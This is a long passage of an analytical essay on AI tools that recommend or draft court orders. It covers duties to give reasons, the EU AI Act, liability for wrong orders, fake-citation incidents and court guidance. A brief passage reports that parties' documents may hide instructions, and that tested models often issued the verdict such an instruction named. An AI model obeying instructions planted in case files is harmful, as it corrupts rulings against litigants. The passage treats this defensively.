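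A court could use the same design to test its own drafts. It would withhold the draft from the judge in a random share of files and have experts check the orders in both groups without knowing which judges had seen a draft. It would also need enough difficult files. If 4% of drafts are wrong, 200 ordinary files will contain about eight wrong drafts, far too few to show whether judges catch them.

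## What reasons must a court be able to give when it has used such a tool?

A court that signs a recommended order still has to explain it as its own decision. In Europe this duty comes from the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court must give reasons for its judgment and let the parties see and answer the material before it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) notes that no case law yet clarifies what these obligations mean for a court that uses AI.

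A court's reasons show the losing party why they lost and help them decide whether an appeal is worth the cost. The reasons also give the appeal court something to review and let the public see how judges use their power. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) argues that every step of a judicial decision must be open to this kind of scrutiny.

The European Court of Human Rights expects courts to answer arguments that could decide the case, but not every argument. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a landlord sued to evict a tenant, who argued that the claim had been brought too late. The appeal court ordered the eviction without mentioning this argument, and the European Court found a violation. By that standard, a court also needs to answer a debtor's letter saying that the notice went to his old address. An order that ignores the letter is defective whether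 a judge, a clerk or a program wrote the text.

Sometimes the file does not show whether the notice arrived. Linna and Linna point out that the judge must still decide, since a court cannot refuse to rule because the matter is unclear. She has to apply the burden of proof, the rule on who loses when the evidence does not settle the question. A default such as "refuse unless notice is shown" already places that burden on one party, so a judge who adopts the program's draft should be able to say why the law places it there.

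### The judge's reasons and the tool's workings

Suppose a judge grants a travel ban because the debt exceeds the threshold and the debtor received proper notice. The search tool had ranked the template for this ban first because the claim resembled hundreds of old ones. That resemblance explains why she saw the template, but it does not justify the ban.

There is a good argument that the judge owes the parties only the justification. Judges get ideas from clerks, textbooks and the parties' own lawyers, and nobody expects a judgment to record where each idea came from. European law has no general rule that judges must reveal what actually led them to a decision. If the judge has read the file, checked the law and written reasons that stand on their own, the justification does not depend on the tool or its output.

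The objection is that the search tool influenced what the judge read. In her reasons, she discusses the authorities she saw, but not a judgment she missed because the tool ranked it fortieth. A clerk also selects authorities, but she can ask him what he left out, and clerks in different courts leave out different things. If every court uses the same search tool, they may all miss the same judgment.

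The objection has limited force when the tool recommends a precedent. If the judge relies on a ruling that sending a notice is enough, she names that ruling in her judgment. The debtor's lawyer can look it up and, if a higher court has since overruled it, appeal without knowing anything about embeddings. Finding grounds for appeal is harder if two lines of rulings conflict and the tool showed the judge only one, because the judgment then looks complete. It is harder still if the debtor has no lawyer. Even then, a list of the rulings the tool displayed would help him more than an account of how it calculated similarity.

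A recommended draft is different because it supplies the reasons as well as the result. The argument for silence depended on the judge having reasons of her own, but a judge who signs a draft without opening the file has none. In *Helle v. Finland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a court may adopt a lower court's reasons, but only if it has itself addressed the essential issues. The same test would suit drafts produced by software. A judge could adopt a draft word for word after checking it against the debtor's letter, but a standard sentence that "the court has considered all objections" would not be enough if she had never seen the letter.

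The debtor cannot tell from the signed order which of these happened. He would need to know at least that a program wrote the draft and whether it did so before the judge looked at the file.

### A score that the defendant could not examine

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the judge gave reasons for the sentence, but the defendant could not examine the tool. Wisconsin prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the court received a report with high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

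Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and records that went into them, but he could not see how COMPAS weighed them, because its maker, Northpointe, treated the weighting as a trade secret. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that being able to check the inputs was enough, and it accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases, it held that a score may not determine the sentence and that judges must state other factors that independently support it. Reports with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, including that the weighting is secret and that some studies have questioned whether the program rates minority offenders too high. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

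The ruling relies on the judge having independent reasons for the sentence, but a defendant can do little to challenge them. Nobody can test whether the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and he may not know himself. The warnings are the same for every defendant, so they gave a defendant in Loomis's position no way to show that his own score was wrong. Being able to check the inputs has some value, because Loomis could have pointed out the error if the program had counted another man's conviction.

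A Kansas appeal court required that minimum a year later in *State v. Walls* (2017). The defendant had received only a summary of the risk assessment that the judge used to set his probation conditions. The court held that he was entitled to the full assessment because he could not otherwise challenge its accuracy. The ruling concerned the questions and answers rather than a secret formula, so it does not contradict *Loomis*.

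European judges have gone further, in cases about credit scores. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" (quoted in Metikoš and Van Domselaar). A formula alone does not satisfy this right, because she must be able to understand how the system used her data and contest the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's interest, a review that Loomis never received.

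The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, so in Metikoš and Van Domselaar's view it would apply to "robot judges" but not to tools that assist human judges. That view may be slightly too narrow, because in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling the Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a bank draws strongly on it. A debtor could argue that a judge who signs every draft without reading it draws strongly on the drafts. To succeed, the debtor would need evidence of how the judge works, which litigants rarely have.

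### Which court tools count as high-risk?

Most of the duties in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) concern AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a court research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a case.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. This would probably rule out a tool that estimated from a debtor's history whether he was likely to pay.

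The provider, usually the developer, decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask for the documents. Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to qualify a system, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act requires human review of high-risk systems, so such review cannot also exempt a system from that category.

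The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of worked examples, applies these tests to court software:

| Tool | Classification | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts payment orders from case data and legal templates | High-risk | It is close to the decision. |
| Analyses the facts, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk | It helps with the core work of judging. |
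| Groups similar cases, finds earlier decisions and suggests passages for the judgment | High-risk as a whole | Its combined output may influence the result. |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | The task is narrow and preparatory. |
| Searches a public case-law database in ordinary language and summarises the results | Exempt | The task is narrow and procedural. |
| Searches by keyword or area of law | Not listed | It is only a search engine. |
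| Builds a timeline of events documented in the evidence | Not listed | It organises facts without evaluating them. |

Point 8(a) joins research and application with "and", which leaves it unclear whether a system must help with both. The examples show that the European Commission considers help with either sufficient. But the guidelines are non-binding drafts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

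No example describes a tool that only ranks templates, as SIGMA does in Brazil. If a similar tool in an EU court sorted files into "contract" and "inheritance" and offered the standard forms for each, its provider could plausibly claim the exemption. If the tool analysed the creditor's request and ranked "grant the ban" above "refuse the ban", it would be suggesting a result and would resemble the system for repetitive cases, which is high-risk even though one of its modules would be exempt on its own.

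Precedent search is harder to classify. The Kazakh search tool scores earlier decisions by their similarity to the claim, so it selects by the facts, as the high-risk example does, but it does not suggest how a precedent applies. A judge could get much the same list by typing a summary of the facts into the exempt database. It would be odd if the debtor's rights depended on whether the judge or the software entered the facts.

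The timeline example favors developers. In the debtor's case, a timeline that leaves out the returned envelope could decide the outcome, even though the tool evaluated nothing. The draft does not address the empirical question of whether such omissions are common enough to justify regulation.

One exempt use could help courts meet the duty to state reasons. A program may compare a judge's finished draft with the file and list factual points the draft has not addressed, provided it does not suggest answers. For example, it could point out that nobody had replied to the debtor's letter. The exemption depends on a person having written the draft, so it would probably not cover a tool that checked its own draft.

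Under the European Commission's draft, a general chatbot can count as high-risk if its provider advertises it for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. The law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) points out that software for lawyers falls outside point 8(a) because lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. A hallucinated precedent can therefore reach the judge through a lawyer's brief even if no system covered by point 8(a) was used.

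### Is a program of written rules an AI system?

These categories apply only if the program is an AI system. Article 3(1) defines one as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, explains that this definition does not cover systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people. Read alone, that explanation seems to exclude every expert system.

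However, the same recital counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that make inference possible, if they infer from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission's guidelines on the definition give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a list of AI technologies with a code for "expert and knowledge-based systems". The list describes what certification bodies are competent to assess, so it does not change the definition, but including that code would make little sense if expert systems could never be AI.

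A rule-based program can be either ordinary software or an AI system. A form that compares a debt with a threshold and prints one of two orders is probably ordinary software, whereas a program like the one for the British Nationality Act, which chains many rules together and works out which facts it needs, is probably an AI system. The Udine tool for Italian criminal law is probably an AI system too, and would then be high-risk if a court used it as intended during a trial.

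A developer could write the two travel ban rules as a few lines of ordinary code or load them into a general inference engine. The debtor would get the same order either way, but the Act might apply only to the second program. To be safe, a court could give the debtor the same explanation in both cases, which takes almost no effort when the inference trace is two lines long.

### What the Act requires courts to tell people

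Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk tool to give the court instructions that explain what the system can and cannot do and enable the court to interpret its output. Under Article 26(11), the court must tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the court clear and meaningful explanations of the tool's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

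A properly reasoned judgment should already contain the main elements of the decision, so Article 86 adds only the duty to explain the tool's role. A court could describe that role by writing, "The registry's program drafted this order from the creditor's claim, and the judge then compared it with the file." It is unclear from the text whether the court must also explain why the program recommended granting the ban. If the provider has successfully claimed an exemption, Article 86 does not apply.

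These duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's amendment postponed the rules for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, but that article depends on a classification that has no effect until December 2027, so a debtor probably cannot use it before then.

A system already in service on that date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The date that counts is when the first unit of a given model entered service. If one court starts using a tool in November 2027, other courts could therefore adopt it unchanged after the rules take effect, and it could remain outside them until 2030.

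### Can a party use the explanation?

The Act does not set out how a litigant can act on an explanation. Metikoš and Van Domselaar observe that the right to an explanation was a late addition and that, apart from a right to lodge a complaint, the Act contains no other procedural rights. A debtor who receives an explanation has to use it in an ordinary appeal, and it may be of little use to him if it arrives after the ordinary deadline.

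An explanation can be general, describing how a system usually works, or specific, explaining a particular output. ADELE, a pilot for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, predicts outcomes but can offer only a general explanation. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on an LLM, classifies a case as grounded in law, not grounded in law or inconclusive, and gives reasons specific to that case. Specific reasons seem more useful for an appeal, but the reasons an LLM gives may not reflect how it reached the classification.

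How much this matters depends on the purpose of contesting a decision. Metikoš and Van Domselaar compare theories of procedural justice that value contesting a decision as a way to correct errors with theories that value it as a form of respect for the litigant. If the aim is to correct errors, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may still help, because the debtor can attack a false statement in it. If the aim is respect, he deserves a true account even when the order would stay the same. Metikoš and Van Domselaar favour a relational theory, in which litigants are social beings and it matters whether the right works in practice. That would count against giving a debtor without a lawyer a technically faithful list of weights.

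An expert system can help a debtor challenge a decision, because its trace gives him both facts and rules to dispute. He can produce the returned envelope, or argue that the law required the notice to arrive. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe how a precedent can also be written as three rules, one for each side and a third that decides which of them prevails. A losing party can then argue that the rule for his side should prevail in his case. But this helps him only if somebody has encoded the rule that favours him.

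A template recommender or an embedding search applies no legal rule that the court could disclose. The court could show the debtor which templates or judgments the tool displayed and in what order. It could also run the file again with one fact changed. Prajescu and Confalonieri use the term semi-factual for an explanation that identifies facts that made no difference. An example is "The tool would have ranked this template first even without any notice", which may be the most useful thing the court could tell the debtor. It does not prove that the court's order is wrong, since the judge may have checked the notice herself, but it gives the debtor good reason to ask whether she did.

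LORE summarises a model's behaviour around one case as an "if ... then" rule, based on how the model's output changes with its input. The rule is an estimate of what the model does near that case, though it can look like the trace of an expert system. A debtor who argues that the rule is bad law may be told that the model never used it.

When an LLM has written a draft, links from its sentences to the case file are probably the most usable information. These links do not show what the draft left out, so the debtor also needs access to the documents the program processed. If he gets them, the right to respond to the material before the court will help him more than any explanation of the model.

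## Who answers for the result, and what keeps a recommendation from becoming the decision?

Suppose the debtor appeals and gets the travel ban lifted by producing the envelope that came back from his old address, but he has already missed his flight. The judge who signed the order answers for it, whether a person or a program wrote it. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, has stressed judges' personal responsibility for all material produced in their name, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025). But the mistake may have started with a programmer, a clerk or an official the debtor has never heard of, and unless someone finds it, the next debtor will get the same order.

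### One wrong order, six possible sources

| Source | What went wrong | Who answers in law | Likely result in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule author | Wrote "sent" where the law requires the notice to arrive | The court that adopted the rule; the author only under a contract or as an employee | Someone corrects the rule, if an appeal exposes it. |
| Training data | Old orders granted bans without checking delivery | No single person, though EU law will require providers of high-risk tools to examine their data | Probably nothing, because nobody can point to one bad file. |
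| Vendor | The software reads an empty "returned mail" field as "delivered" | The vendor, to the court under its contract and to EU regulators if the tool is high-risk | The vendor fixes the fault if the court notices and complains. |
| Court administration | Connected the tool to a database that does not record returned mail | The state, where national law allows claims for court errors | An internal review, if anyone asks for one. |
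| Clerk | Scanned the envelope into another debtor's file | The clerk, to the employer | A reprimand or new instructions. |
| Judge | Signed without opening the file | The judge, through an appeal and, for serious neglect, discipline | The appeal court lifts the ban. |

The debtor will have trouble getting compensation from any of them. Judges in the United States have absolute immunity from damages for judicial acts, and many other countries protect judges similarly so that losing parties can't threaten them with lawsuits. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products covers software, but it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed flight.

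Making the judge answer for the whole order helps the debtor, who can challenge it without finding out whose mistake it was. It also prevents the judge from using AI as an excuse. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* reports that Birss called it "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for citing a case that does not exist.

Holding the judge responsible doesn't do much to prevent the next mistake, because she didn't write the rule, choose the database or buy the software. If she starts checking every notice herself, she protects the debtors in her own court, but other judges still get the same drafts. A court therefore also needs a named official who is responsible for the tool, receives reports of wrong drafts and can switch it off.

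### Finding the fault with an inference trace

An inference trace narrows the search for a fault. For the debtor's order, it contains a debt, two dates and two rules, which an investigator can check in turn. If the posting record shows 3 April, not 3 March, the notice went out after the creditor requested the ban, and the fault is in the data. If the dates are right but the statute requires the notice to arrive, the fault is in Rule 1.

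Responsibility for the returned envelope is harder to assign, because a trace lists only the facts the program received. The trace would look the same whether the clerk had misfiled the envelope, the database had no field for returned mail, or the vendor's software had skipped that field. It also doesn't show whether the judge opened the file.

The trace also does not show who chose "sent" over "arrived" in a rule, so the court needs a record of who wrote and approved each version of each rule. The court should also save the trace with the signed order, because running the file again after an amendment may apply newer rules.

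A learned model has no rule that a court can compare with the statute. Rerunning the file with a different notice can show that notice doesn't affect the tool's output, but not whether the fault came from the old orders, the developer's design or a court that bought the tool without testing it. Even this check requires the original version of the model, and Williams (2026) warns in *From Process to Evidence* that AI models change continuously, sometimes under the same version name. To reconstruct an error later, a court has to keep the input, the prompt and the tool version.

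### Two federal orders that skipped review

In response to questions from Senator Charles Grassley, the two American federal judges who had to correct AI-assisted documents in 2025 both wrote to the head of the federal courts' administrative office to explain what had gone wrong.

The first document was an opinion in a New Jersey securities case, published on 30 June 2025. Neals (2025), the judge, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers prohibited this, but he had communicated the policy only verbally. The second was a temporary restraining order issued on 20 July in a case brought by a teachers' federation in Mississippi. Wingate (2025), the judge, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the docket.

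The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the errors in the two orders together. They included misquotations of state law, references to people who did not appear in the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants.

Both judges wrote that every draft in their chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including checks with citation software, but that in each case an early draft was docketed without that review. By their account, an instruction to review more carefully would not have helped, though a filing system that blocked any order until the judge had confirmed the final version might have.

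Defence lawyers alerted the court in both cases. In New Jersey they sent a letter on 22 July, and in Mississippi they asked the court to clarify or correct its order, which it replaced on 23 July. A debtor who never answers the claim has no lawyer to alert the court.

Neals now has a written AI policy and says he has strengthened his review process. Wingate requires a second law clerk to review each draft independently before it reaches him, and staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases should expose an invented precedent immediately, since there would be nothing to print, but someone would still have to check the case file to catch an invented quotation from a defendant.

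The judges also removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would cite them. Removing them protects other litigants but makes the errors harder to study. Wingate notes that his order is still available as an exhibit to a later motion, and the final New Jersey opinion has a footnote acknowledging the withdrawn draft.

### Fake cases in California orders

In March 2026 a California appeal court criticised a lower court for an order that cited two nonexistent cases. After Joan Torres Campos and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership, Torres asked for shared custody of a dog named Kyra, and Munoz refused. A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, ruled for Munoz and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The commissioner then approved the lawyer's text as matching the oral ruling.

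The opinion, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, traces one fake case, *Marriage of Twigg*, from document to document. Munoz said she had found it in a Reddit article about pet custody that a friend had sent her. It went from there into her sworn declaration, then into the order her opponent's lawyer drafted, and from the order into a brief in the appeal court. Her lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, insisted there that the case was real. When she had to produce a copy, she admitted it did not exist and said she had assumed the citations in the court's record had already been vetted.

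Nothing in this history suggests that the commissioner used AI. The appeal court later added a footnote using the case to illustrate why even judges who do not use generative AI need to check the orders lawyers submit. It is less clear whether a party used AI. The Reddit article could have come from a chatbot or from its author's imagination. Bonar also gave the fake case a date and further citations that were not in the article, and neither her response to the court nor her client's declaration explained where these came from.

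The appeal court held that the order's reliance on fake cases was an error, and it imposed sanctions on Bonar. But it let the order stand because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and had not objected in time. Torres, who had lost under the order, therefore gained nothing by exposing the error. This is hard on Torres, but it gives lawyers a reason to check what they draft for a judge.

A second case two months later was worse. A mother in Fresno had requested a protective order for her son against his father. The father's closing brief cited a nonexistent case and misstated the statutory definition of abuse, and the mother's lawyer pointed out both errors. The judge then copied the passage into her ruling almost word for word, including a missing space after a section symbol. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), the California Court of Appeal reversed the ruling and directed that a different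 judge take over the case. Its opinion does not mention AI.

These two courts made the mistake that people fear judges will make with recommended drafts, but lawyers had written these drafts. A policy that applies only when a judge uses AI would have covered neither court. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* argues that signing a proposed order is an endorsement, not a clerical act, and describes how a fake case gains credibility with each document that repeats it. A tool trained on signed orders, or one that searches them for precedents, could repeat the fake case and add to its credibility.

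### What court rules now require

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for England and Wales on 9 October, takes a "cautious but positive" approach. AI may support judges' decisions but not replace them. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Responsibility for the tools themselves lies with a central steering group, which is the only route for approving and overseeing them and also receives concerns. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) also covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff, who are often the first to use a tool.

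Birss wrote part of a judgment with ChatGPT in 2023. Verification was easy for him because, as he explained, he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable text. A judge who opens a draft travel ban without having read the file can't recognise an error as easily, but she has the same duty to verify the draft.

Quebec's courts took a stricter line in guidelines released on 4 September 2026. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate their own text, to find information in specified sources and to do some administrative work. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence, decide a case or write reasons. The guidelines state, "No error can be attributed to the tool used" (quoted in Global News, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*). *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI* (Carolino, 2026)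 reports that the courts gave their lack of an approved, secure AI tool of their own as one reason for the guidelines.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the principle. But in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he complains that the guidelines list prohibitions and leave judges unsure how to use the technology properly. For example, a judge may have AI summarise who said what and in what order, but not what matters. Shniger thinks this ignores that AI is good at pointing out inconsistencies. Because the parties' documents may contain hidden instructions, the guidelines also warn against giving them to an AI tool unless someone has verified their content, but they do not define what that verification involves.

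His criticism is fair about verification, but the warning is sensible, because models in the tests by Sadhu and colleagues often produced the verdict specified in a hidden instruction. A judge whose court has no approved tool may also be better off with a clear prohibition than with advice on using a public chatbot carefully. The guidelines have another gap, though, because they cover generative AI, and a rule-based program like Kazakhstan's, which prepares a complete draft order, would seem to fall outside them.

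Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, issued in March 2025, lets judges use generative AI to help draft decisions, provided that they review the text and remain fully responsible for it. Judges can choose whether to mention the use of AI in the decision, so the parties may never learn of it. However, the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

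Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, applies mainly to the people who build a high-risk tool. They must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, stop the system, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the court to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for review or requires the court to check whether overseers catch errors. A tool with a clear warning and a working "reject" button could satisfy Article 14 even if nobody ever used the button. For most court tools, these duties start only in December 2027.

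U.S. federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after the faulty order in Mississippi. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), it recommends that users independently verify all AI output and cautions against delegating decisions. It also holds accountable both the people who use AI and those who approve its use, which could include a court administrator who introduces a bad tool.

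India's Supreme Court has published draft rules that go further than any of these. They would ban risk scores in court processes and any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" AI system that may materially affect a party's rights or liberty, according to The Indian Express' *Supreme Court panel proposes complete ban on using AI to decide verdicts*. Read strictly, this wording could prevent courts from using most neural models to draft travel bans, but let them keep using a program with two written rules.

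Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, suggested a sliding scale in an October 2026 speech, summarised in the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026). On this scale, the case for AI is strongest where it gathers information, weaker where it analyses that information or proposes an outcome, and weakest where it writes the court's reasons. The scale seems a better guide than a simple line between support and decision. It would place a draft travel ban at the riskier end, since the draft proposes the outcome and supplies the reasons. But when an order depends on the size of a debt, most of the danger may lie in gathering the facts.

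### Verification without a method

Nearly all these rules tell judges to verify AI output, but few explain how. Williams, who works for an appellate court in New York, examined ten sets of documents that govern or guide AI use in the state's courts, including court rules, ethics opinions and training materials. The documents repeatedly call for error rates, independent tests and lists of unsuitable uses. Williams found that most of this evidence does not exist and that institutions rely instead on training, checklists and human review.

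A New York rule that took effect on 1 June 2026 offers judges a model rule they can adopt for lawyers and parties. Anyone who files a document prepared with AI would have to review it carefully and make sure it contains no fictitious cases. Judges and court staff have a separate interim policy, which declares general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing. When the court's technology division approves a tool, it confirms that the tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for a particular task. A judge could easily assume that a tool on the approved list is also suitable for the task.

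Williams separates errors that appear in the text, such as an invented case, from omissions, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the work the tool was meant to save. This may be slightly too pessimistic about omissions, because a judge who knows that mailed notices are often returned can look for returned mail without rereading the whole file. But the judge has to know what tends to be missing, and Williams says courts lack that evidence.

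A written duty to verify can also fail. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case Williams describes, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though their law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output.

Williams proposes measuring how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. He writes that no such body of evidence exists for legal AI. The trial of the Default Assistant in Los Angeles is a partial exception. It recorded how often law students accepted the tool's mistakes, but it covers only one tool and one type of case.

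### Four minutes for a file

A common objection to all these rules is that a signature under time pressure is not real control. Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each request for default judgment, and an average file has about 55 pages. Reading every page would leave them a little over four seconds per page. Four minutes also allows about 34 seconds for each of the seven requirements in the researchers' checklist. A judge who signs afterwards may spend even less time on the request.

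The objection is largely right about reading the file, but four minutes can be enough for a targeted check. Students who had the tool's links to the evidence took about four minutes and caught most of its mistakes. The 34 seconds are enough to compare a date with a linked page, but not to search 55 pages for a letter the tool omitted.

Spending more time on every file would add a lot of work. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests a year take 2,000 hours. They would take 7,000 hours at 14 minutes each, the time the research assistants needed per case to audit the court's judgments.

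A court could instead divide the same 2,000 hours unevenly, with staff spending two minutes on each of 25,000 files and 14 minutes on each of 5,000 chosen at random. If 4% of files contain a defect serious enough to refuse judgment, the longer reviews would cover about 200 such files a year, enough to show which defects recur. The other 1,000 or so defective files would get an even shorter check than they do now, so a court should divide the time this way only if it uses what it learns to correct the tool or the checklist.

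Having to sign may make even a hurried judge careful, because she will have to answer for mistakes, but only if the mistakes come to light. Suppose 40 of 1,000 signed default judgments are wrong. If debtors challenge judgments as rarely as debtors in Los Angeles respond to claims, 6% of the time, the judge will hear about two or three of the 40. She could sign for years and reasonably believe that the drafts are nearly always right.

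The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* reports that Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, warned of a "gradual drift" from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised outcomes. She fears that courts will lose control this way. Judges in such a court never choose to hand over the decision, but they come to rely on the drafts after finding many of them fine.

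### Does the public blame judges who override an algorithm?

Fear of blame, like time pressure, might lead a judge to follow a recommendation. She might expect less blame for a bad result if she follows the recommendation, or more if she rejects it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public assigns blame this way in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), using two survey experiments on three representative samples of Americans. Participants read about a judge who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice, and then assigned blame for the result.

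The experiments did not support either fear. Agreeing with the algorithm did not generally protect the judge from blame, and disagreeing did not expose her to more. Advice from an algorithm did not have a significantly different effect from advice from other sources. However, participants with more general trust in elites blamed the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm. Participants also blamed a judge more when they thought she had agreed with it to avoid responsibility.

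This is mildly reassuring for a judge who wants to refuse a draft. But the participants were members of the public reacting to a short description, while a judge may care more about an appeal court, a promotion committee or a court president who wants faster decisions. She may also fear blame that the public would not assign, and that fear alone could make her sign. A more direct experiment would ask judges what they expect to happen if they override a draft and the outcome is bad.

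### Safeguards and what they can catch

| Safeguard | Failure it targets | Tested in courts? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge records a view before seeing the draft | The draft shapes her view of the file | Apparently not. Some judges say they decide first, but nobody has measured the effect. |
| The tool shows several options | A single draft becomes the default | SIGMA lists all of a chamber's templates, but no published test measures the effect. |
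| Each claim links to its source | Invented or misread facts and citations | Partly. Law students tested it in the Los Angeles trial, but not court staff. |
| Rejecting a draft takes no extra effort | Judges sign to save work | Apparently not. |
| The software logs what the judge did with each draft | Nobody knows how often judges change or refuse drafts | Brazil requires records of AI use, but no published study shows whether they reduce errors. |
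| Someone audits a random sample | Errors that no party reports | Yes, in Los Angeles, where an audit found wrong judgments. Its effect on later errors is unknown. |
| The court discloses its use of the tool | Parties cannot challenge a draft they do not know about | Not for its effect on appeals or errors. |

A recorded view is useful only if the judge has looked at the file before writing it. If the only question on the screen is "grant or refuse?", a judge in a hurry will type "grant" and move on. A better question for travel bans would be "Where did the notice go, and on which page is the proof?" At thirty seconds per file, answering it for 30,000 files would take 250 hours a year, so a court might start with a sample and see whether those orders contain fewer errors.

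To make overriding a draft as easy as accepting it, the program could prepare a complete draft refusal alongside every draft grant and vary which one comes first. CEPEJ's advice that judges need not justify an override also makes overriding easier, but the court then loses information about what was wrong with the draft. A court could ask for a short reason in a random sample of both accepted and rejected drafts, so that neither choice means more paperwork.

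Links cover only what a draft mentions, so the tool could also list the pages the draft did not use. If the list includes "page 40: returned envelope", the judge can click to open that page. But the list will still be long in a 55-page file, and the tool may describe the envelope only as "correspondence".

Logs can put new pressure on judges if court presidents use them to rank judges by speed or by agreement with the tool. According to Williams, New York keeps the prompts of judges and court staff as records subject to audit and disclosure. These records help reconstruct errors, but keeping them may discourage a judge from asking a tool a question that she would ask a clerk in private.

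An audit can test the tool and the judges who review its drafts. The court could plant known errors in some drafts, such as a notice date that does not match the posting record, and count how many the judges catch. The filing system would have to block every planted draft so that none could take effect. If judges caught 40 of 50 errors, the catch rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Judges might resent being tested, so they should agree to it beforehand and know that the results will be used to improve the process and not to discipline them.

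Regularly withholding the draft in some files would also keep judges in practice at writing decisions. Menon lists fading skills among the risks of working with AI, along with over-reliance and hidden delegation by institutions. A judge who has signed prepared orders for five years may find it hard to write a refusal from scratch.

How much a disclosure helps depends on its wording. The American interim guidance only recommends that users consider whether to disclose AI use and to whom. A standard line that "AI may have assisted in preparing this order" would help the debtor about as little as the standard warnings on risk scores helped defendants after *Loomis*. It would help him more to be told that the program drafted the order from the creditor's request and the notice database, without checking whether the notice arrived. He could then send the court a photograph of the envelope as evidence.
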